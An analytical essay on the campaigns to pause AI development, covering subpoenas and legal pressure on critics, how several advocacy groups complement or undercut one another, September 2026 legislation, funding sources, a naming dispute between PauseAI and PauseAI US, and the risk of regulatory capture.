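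In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised it, at least seven according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena at dinner time to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small organisation that had supported California's SB 53. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, since Encode had filed a brief supporting him in the case. Encode said he wasn't funding it. StopAI also had a subpoena served on Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. OpenAI can afford far more lawyers than Encode can, so such legal demands are a much heavier burden on the critics.

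Governments have pushed back as well. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. British law has become much harsher towards disruptive protest. In 2024 a court jailed Hallam for five years, and four others for four years each, for planning the same M25 protests that seem to have helped Friends of the Earth. Appeal judges later shortened the sentences, but Pull the Plug's members still risk far more than Kaufmyn's seven days if they move from hotel function rooms to road protests.

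Opponents could easily portray the campaigns as foreign or secretly funded. PauseAI is a Dutch foundation whose largest funder is American, and ControlAI is a British organisation that lobbies Congress. Both facts are public, and neither is sinister for groups that want an international agreement. Pull the Plug is more vulnerable to the charge. It complains that a handful of American companies control AI, but its organisers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds its campaign. The group can't easily rebut rumours about a funder it won't name. It would help to publish the name or, if the donor objects, to find another donor.

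### Whether a fight back means the protests are working

Campaigners often treat opposition as proof of influence. In an article reposted by Vote Earth Now, Dana Fisher, a sociologist who has studied climate activism for more than two decades, says that activists meet repression "when their activism is starting to resonate and work". Just Stop Oil is the best example supporting this view. Dozens of its members went to jail, and in 2025 it ended its campaign of disruption, saying that its demand for no new oil and gas licences had become government policy.

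But a group can also provoke repression by annoying people without achieving anything. Motorists would have wanted Just Stop Oil off the M25 whatever its cause. Looking at whom opponents chose to attack and what they were trying to prevent helps distinguish influence from annoyance.

Kaufmyn's prosecution is weak evidence that StopAI frightened OpenAI, because it looks like an ordinary response to chaining a door shut. Police offered to let her protest on the pavement, and the city would presumably have charged someone who chained the same door over an issue unrelated to AI.

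The political money is stronger evidence of influence, but not of the disruptive protesters' influence. Leading the Future targeted the sponsor of a law about safety plans and incident reports, OpenAI subpoenaed a group that lobbied for a similar law, and Trump's task force targets state legislation. In each case, the industry or its allies were fighting people working on legislation.

This weakens Fournes's argument against disruption somewhat, because moderate campaigners were heavily attacked even though they had not staged disruptive protests. It also weakens the argument for disruption, since the companies seem to worry most about opponents who can change the law. If the industry's committees spend heavily in 2028 against members of Congress who sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill, campaigners for a pause will have a clearer sign that the industry's donors think it might pass.

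## How several organisations help and hinder one another

The AI industry's main political network has one demand, a single national framework to replace stricter state laws. The campaigns for a pause, by contrast, consist of at least eight organisations with different demands, overlapping donors and, in a few cases, nearly identical names. Some supporters see no problem with this, because they think several groups with roughly similar aims should win something.

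A little arithmetic is on their side. Suppose ten groups each want a different law, and each has a 10% chance of getting it through the next Congress. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

But suppose only two of the ten laws would halt the training of more capable models. The chance that at least one of those passes is 19%, and probably lower, because the industry would fight them hardest. Having many groups could therefore make some kind of AI law likely without making a pause likely.

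### What the anti-nuclear movement stopped

The best-known objection to the many-groups argument is that the anti-nuclear movement seems to have succeeded against power stations rather than bombs. A power station needs permits, takes years to build and has neighbours who may object. On this view, a movement stops what it can, which may be the wrong thing. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because power companies burned more coal.

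The usual reply is that the world's stockpile of warheads has fallen. If protesters deserve even a small share of the credit, that might outweigh the lost reactors, though the steepest cuts to the stockpile came after the American freeze campaign had faded.

Claims that protesters stopped nuclear reactors call for as much caution as claims that they got rid of the warheads. American utilities cancelled around 120 planned reactors, many of them because of rising costs, high interest rates and slow growth in demand for electricity. Public opposition had a clearer effect in Austria, where voters narrowly rejected a finished power station at Zwentendorf in 1978 and it never opened.

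The test ban of 1963 is probably the best evidence on both sides. Parents were frightened of radioactive fallout in milk, and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave several protest groups much of the credit for the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. The groups together helped win a treaty that stopped the two countries' tests from contaminating milk, but the arms race continued.

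Data centres are the obvious equivalent in AI. Formosa Deportiva's repost of a Guardian report quotes Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calling them a "very physical, concrete object of protest". Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity known mainly for defending the green belt, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. That is several times the number of people who volunteered for PauseAI worldwide in its best week. The American government has already responded to this kind of anger without conceding much. Landes describes a White House pledge in which companies made voluntary promises about power supply and infrastructure costs, with no binding rules for frontier models.

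The analogy fails in one respect, though. Companies need data centres to train frontier models, so enough local limits would eventually slow training, whereas closing a reactor doesn't dismantle a warhead. The limits have delayed very little so far. If they start to work, companies might build data centres in countries where a treaty's inspectors would struggle to get in, which would leave campaigners worse off.

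A ban passed only in Britain would be more like the case of the German reactors, because the work could continue in California. The argument for having many groups works best when each group's success slows the same work rather than moving it elsewhere.

### Four roles

PauseAI has a different reason to think that the groups add up, which is that they do different jobs. It takes the idea from Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist, whose thinking grew partly out of the campaign against nuclear power. In 1978 he met organisers from the Clamshell Alliance, less than a year after police had arrested more than 1,400 people at the site of a planned power station in Seabrook, New Hampshire. He expected them to be pleased with themselves and found them convinced that they had failed. (One of Seabrook's two reactors opened in 1990. The owners abandoned the other.)

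Moyer later argued that a movement needs people in four roles at once, and that each role has a good and a bad version. Da Rui and Fournes assign the AI groups to these roles.

| Role | What it contributes | Who fills it, according to PauseAI | How it goes wrong, according to Moyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Makes concern seem normal and respectable | Science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, researchers who resign | Believes official reassurances |
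| Change agent | Organises the public and builds coalitions | PauseAI | Pursues a perfect vision and ignores other approaches |
| Reformer | Drafts laws and persuades officials | ControlAI, MIRI | Settles for minor reforms |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling | Turns to violence, or disrupts for its own sake |

Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to put PauseAI in the last row, with the rebels, because it holds protests. They say it uses protests to show how many serious people care, and that a change agent whom the public mistakes for a rebel loses credibility. Their essay says that all the roles need each other, but it shows little enthusiasm for rebels and doesn't name any. PauseAI's British chapter has been less cautious, since it marched with Pull the Plug, whose protests include interrupting dinners.

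They call the scheme a practitioner's rule of thumb, which seems fair, because the groups don't stay within its categories. ControlAI collects signatures from the public as well as from politicians. PauseAI's German chapter has its own lobbyist, who does much the same work as ControlAI's staff, and the two organisations attended an event together at the Bundestag in June.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gave an example of how organisations with different roles can help each other. PauseAI France had publicly criticised the claims of Luc Julia, a well-known French sceptic about AI risk, in detail, and the commenter thought Julia's credibility had since declined. An organisation like CeSIA would have found such public criticism hard to make because officials might hesitate to invite an institute that attacks famous engineers, whereas PauseAI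 France had less to lose.

These roles can also conflict. Fournes says that Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who make concern about AI respectable, deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect his position in the middle. That may be wise, but it means PauseAI can't draw much on his authority. The CeSIA commenter notes that a Future of Life Institute statement attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wonders whether advocacy groups have lower status. Fournes attributes the difference to money and reach.

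Da Rui and Fournes also claim that at the assembly after the London march in February 2026, people who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the pause "of their own accord". A participant disputed this, saying that about eight people at each table listed their worries and one person then read out a longer list. Extinction was on that list because some of those present already believed in the risk, and the organisers had agreed before the march to call for a pause. If the participant is right, the event shows that the groups could march and meet together, but not that either recruited from the other.

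### September 2026 as a test

If the four roles reinforce one another, some sign of it should have appeared in September 2026, when protests, two bills and calls to pace AI development all came within three weeks.

| Date | What happened | Known link to a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders announced his bill | ControlAI advised on it |
| 7 September | Stuart Russell warned an audience in Westminster that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was a serious possibility | Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement and spoken at PauseAI's conference |
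| 8 September | Alex Sobel introduced the British bill | ControlAI wrote it |
| The same week | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | PauseAI organised protests in response |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers backed the British bill | ControlAI had spent nearly two years briefing them and their colleagues |
| Mid-September | Dario Amodei called for pacing | None known |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduced their bill | Employees of AI companies endorsed it |

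ControlAI is the best-documented link. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* reports that it also advised on the American bill. The two bills look related, since both restrict "precursors" of superintelligence and seek a worldwide ban. Russell is another link, because three of the organisations and one StopAI defendant have used his authority in the past year or so.

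The protests are much harder to connect to the bills. Sanders announced his plan before PauseAI's emergency protests, so they can't have caused it. PauseAI US had been lobbying Congress for years and may have made the idea more familiar there, but no published source traces the bill to that lobbying.

The bill's sponsors used calls for pacing in their argument. In the press release that Orlando Advocate reposted, they complained that companies claimed to want to slow down while investing hundreds of billions of dollars in going faster. But Sanders had announced the bill before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have prompted it either.

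A simpler explanation for the timing is that everybody was reacting to the same events, not persuading one another. Sanders's office cited the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the bill, MeriTalk reported, and Mynet says the Hugging Face attack in particular made legislators more aware. PauseAI's sign-ups rose after the same attack.

ControlAI's readiness that month is some evidence for the reformer's role. To show that the roles strengthen one another, campaigners would need to compare cases. ControlAI knows which politicians it briefed and which of them signed its statement, and PauseAI's email tool should show which politicians heard from constituents. The two groups could combine their British records to check whether a briefing was more likely to lead to a signature when constituents had written first. They would have to allow for some MPs getting more letters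 about everything. The answer would also help a donor decide whether to spend the next £50,000 on organisers or briefers.

### Choosing the weakest ask

Having more groups also gives a legislator more ways to look concerned without supporting a pause. Suppose a senator hears from four of them. One wants a ban on superintelligence, another wants a treaty to pause, a third wants a citizens' assembly, and the fourth wants companies to keep the ability to switch off their models. She co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which already has supporters in both parties, and the groups that backed it thank her. When volunteers from PauseAI US visit her office, she can truthfully say that she has acted on AI safety and pleased people who fear extinction.

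Politicians have a growing number of AI proposals to choose from. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that likely 2028 presidential candidates, including Maryland governor Wes Moore, were rushing out their own. Landes points out that Representative Ansari's call for action after the midterms contained three separate demands, for a pause, regulation and a ban. A colleague could support only regulation and still claim to have answered her call.

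Extreme demands may not make moderate ones look reasonable, because the radical flank effect seems to depend more on a group's methods than on its aims.

Groups could reduce the problem without agreeing on a single demand. When ControlAI thanks a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, it could say in the same sentence that the bill would let companies keep building superintelligence. ControlAI would lose little by doing this, and the thanks would be harder to use as an excuse for not going further.

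Groups also diverge. On *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the sign-up page for its December march, Pull The Plug invites people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but someone marching because they were worried about extinction would have to tick "Other". The two groups may have had good reasons for marching separately that autumn, but a journalist estimating attendance would have seen two smaller crowds instead of one larger one.

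### Two organisations, one name

PauseAI's efforts to distance itself from PauseAI US probably won't work very well, as a commenter on the fundraising essay explained. When either organisation does something good, the other gets some of the credit, and disclaimers won't prevent that unless one of them changes its name. Each presumably also gets some of the blame for the other's mistakes.

The dispute is mostly about Holly Elmore's public criticism of people who work for AI companies. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was leaving a large grantmaker for Anthropic, she wrote "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Liron Shapira introduces an interview he hosted in which Elmore accuses several respected figures in AI safety of selling out, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and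 Shapira himself. He says he pushed back when she psychoanalysed people, but credits her with a record of making it possible to discuss uncomfortable truths.

In the discussion under the essay, the commenter davekasten made the most detailed complaint. He said that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He listed attacks on other people, including Amanda Askell of Anthropic, and said that Yudkowsky had publicly objected to those. He said he had asked both organisations to speak up and both had refused. He wanted PauseAI to be franker about how closely the two had been linked at the start. He also said he still told some people that, given their values, donating to PauseAI US made sense.

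Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, defended Elmore. He wrote that people who join AI companies hear mostly praise online, so it is useful for somebody to tell them seriously that the work is wrong. PauseAI US staff also said that their main priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices, regardless of what Elmore posted. One reader called the staff's answers a dishonest deflection. Another read through Elmore's posts, liked a lot of them and considered donating.

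Elmore didn't reply in that discussion. In an earlier one, she wrote that she wanted people to join because they wanted to work for a pause, "not bc I was nice to them". In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she also responded to a different charge, that she had misdescribed a protest. She called the misdescription an unfortunate mistake that she had tried hard to fix, and said that her first employee would check future communications. She was hurt that her critic's account read like an accusation of lying.

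A comment thread can't show whether her approach gains more support than it loses. It might deter a few people from taking jobs at AI companies, which she would count as a success, but it evidently makes some potential allies in Washington unwilling to work with her. Either way, the results affect PauseAI, which has no say in her approach.

The name also affects donations. Under an appeal for PauseAI, Cuba invited a reader to talk about giving to PauseAI US instead. The reader had been leaning towards PauseAI US because most of his money was in an American fund that pays out to registered charities. PauseAI US is a registered charity, while PauseAI is a Dutch foundation. Elmore, for her part, once complained that a group whose founders she had expelled, presumably StopAI, had been "basically stealing our name".

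The obvious solution is for one of the organisations to change its name, but it would lose three years of publicity, and each can reasonably think that the other should be the one to change.

### Who pays

The groups compete for a small number of donors, and their budgets are very unequal.

| Organisation | Scale | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Spent $17 million in 2024 | Mostly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum |
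| MIRI | Several million dollars a year | Individual donors, including large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 |
| ControlAI | About ten times PauseAI's budget, according to Fournes | Grants and donations |
| Irreplaceable | A seven-figure budget | Not named in its launch coverage |
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 in its first three years | The Future of Life Institute is the largest funder; its French chapter has over 100 paying members |
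| PauseAI US | Three employees | Donations, and a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute |
| Pull the Plug | About 300 members | An anonymous person in the AI industry, as well as memberships and other gifts |

The Future of Life Institute funds two organisations that no longer get on, and runs its own campaign with a different demand. It may want to support several approaches. But groups that share a donor are less independent than they look, and the 65% in the opening example depended on the groups' chances being independent. If the institute lost interest in protest, two of the ten chances would shrink together.

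The bigger worry is money from the AI industry. The Guardian reports that tech insiders fund several of the campaigns. Some older connections are public. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Carlsmith used to work for, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Now that investors can trade Anthropic's shares, employees who worry about AI may have large sums to give away. One commenter wanted to support groups that wouldn't soon receive large amounts of Anthropic money, and thought Elmore's hostility to the company made PauseAI US a good candidate.

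A donor like this can influence a campaign without giving orders. A campaign that hopes for a grant from people who own Anthropic shares might talk more about audits and less about stopping development. But people inside the industry are sometimes the most alarmed, and a campaign that refused all their money would depend even more on one or two institutes. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders who don't know where Pull the Plug's donor works can't check whether the group is harder on the employer's rivals than on the employer.

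Recruiting paying members is a slower way to reduce a campaign's dependence on a few large funders. A hundred members in France can't fund a treaty campaign, but it wouldn't have to close if one of them withdrew support.

### The capture argument

Some AI safety researchers think the groups could succeed in raising public anger and then lose control of it. Their argument has five steps.

1. Campaigners gather a large amount of political will behind the idea of stopping AI.
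2. The campaigners are not very skilled political operators.
3. When unskilled people hold a lot of political will, skilled ones tend to take it over.
4. The new holders have no particular reason to want what the campaigners wanted.
5. So the campaigners are really working for whatever the new holders want, whatever their leaflets say.

AI companies could, for example, take over a research panel by setting up a body to regulate themselves and then getting that body a seat on the panel. If governments later signed a treaty, the companies could obtain an exemption for international safety research and carry on much as before, with fewer competitors.

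The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the standard precedent for this argument, is too complicated to support it fully. In 1892, when the commission was five years old, Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight it. "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it," he wrote. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that many railroads had wanted federal regulation all along, to end their price wars.

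Other historians disagree. Railroads spent the 1890s weakening the commission in court, which would have been odd if it served them. Albro Martin argued that once Congress gave the commission real power over prices, it held them so low that the railroads couldn't invest. From 1935 it also regulated trucking, and made it hard for new firms to enter. So the railroads didn't simply control the commission from the start. Different interests got their way at different times, and most of the public that had demanded the commission in the 1880s had stopped paying attention.

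Da Rui and Fournes take the argument seriously, and Fournes's colleagues have answered it. They rely on a clear demand and on policy organisations to write proposals that are hard to subvert. They also want to spread power between the centre and the chapters, so that nobody can take over the movement by taking over its head office, and to teach members to expect tricks. A director of PauseAI Australia gave the example of a volunteer who suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI. At a meeting of national chapters, someone with experience of climate campaigning saw within minutes how companies could use the guidelines for a sham, as polluters had done with green labels.

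These sensible precautions would probably protect PauseAI, but they do less to protect the law. The capture in the railroad story happened inside a commission, years after the marches, and PauseAI doesn't usually write policy or sit on panels. A member who notices that an exemption has ruined a bill still needs a way to stop it. A clear ask also protects only one organisation at a time. With eight asks in circulation, a company can support the one it likes best and quote that group's supporters against the rest.

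Commenters also found weaknesses in the argument. It applies to any attempt at regulation, including quiet diplomacy, though a private negotiation may be harder to hijack than a public campaign. It also omits the relevant comparison, with doing nothing. A world where two favoured companies do all the dangerous research might be slightly safer than one where a dozen companies race, but it might also be harder to fix, because the two companies would be helping to write the rules. Public anger about AI is rising whether or not PauseAI organises it, so the choice may be whether the people who lead it have thought about capture.

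MeriTalk reports that under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a board of AI experts would advise a new department. A large proportion of the people who know most about frontier AI have worked for the companies developing it or own shares in them. The sponsors could bar anyone with a financial stake in a frontier developer from the board. That would exclude some useful people, perhaps including employees who endorsed the bill, but they could still give evidence. The campaigns agree on little, but they could probably agree on a short list of exemptions that would make all of them oppose the bill, and publish it before the committees start work in January.
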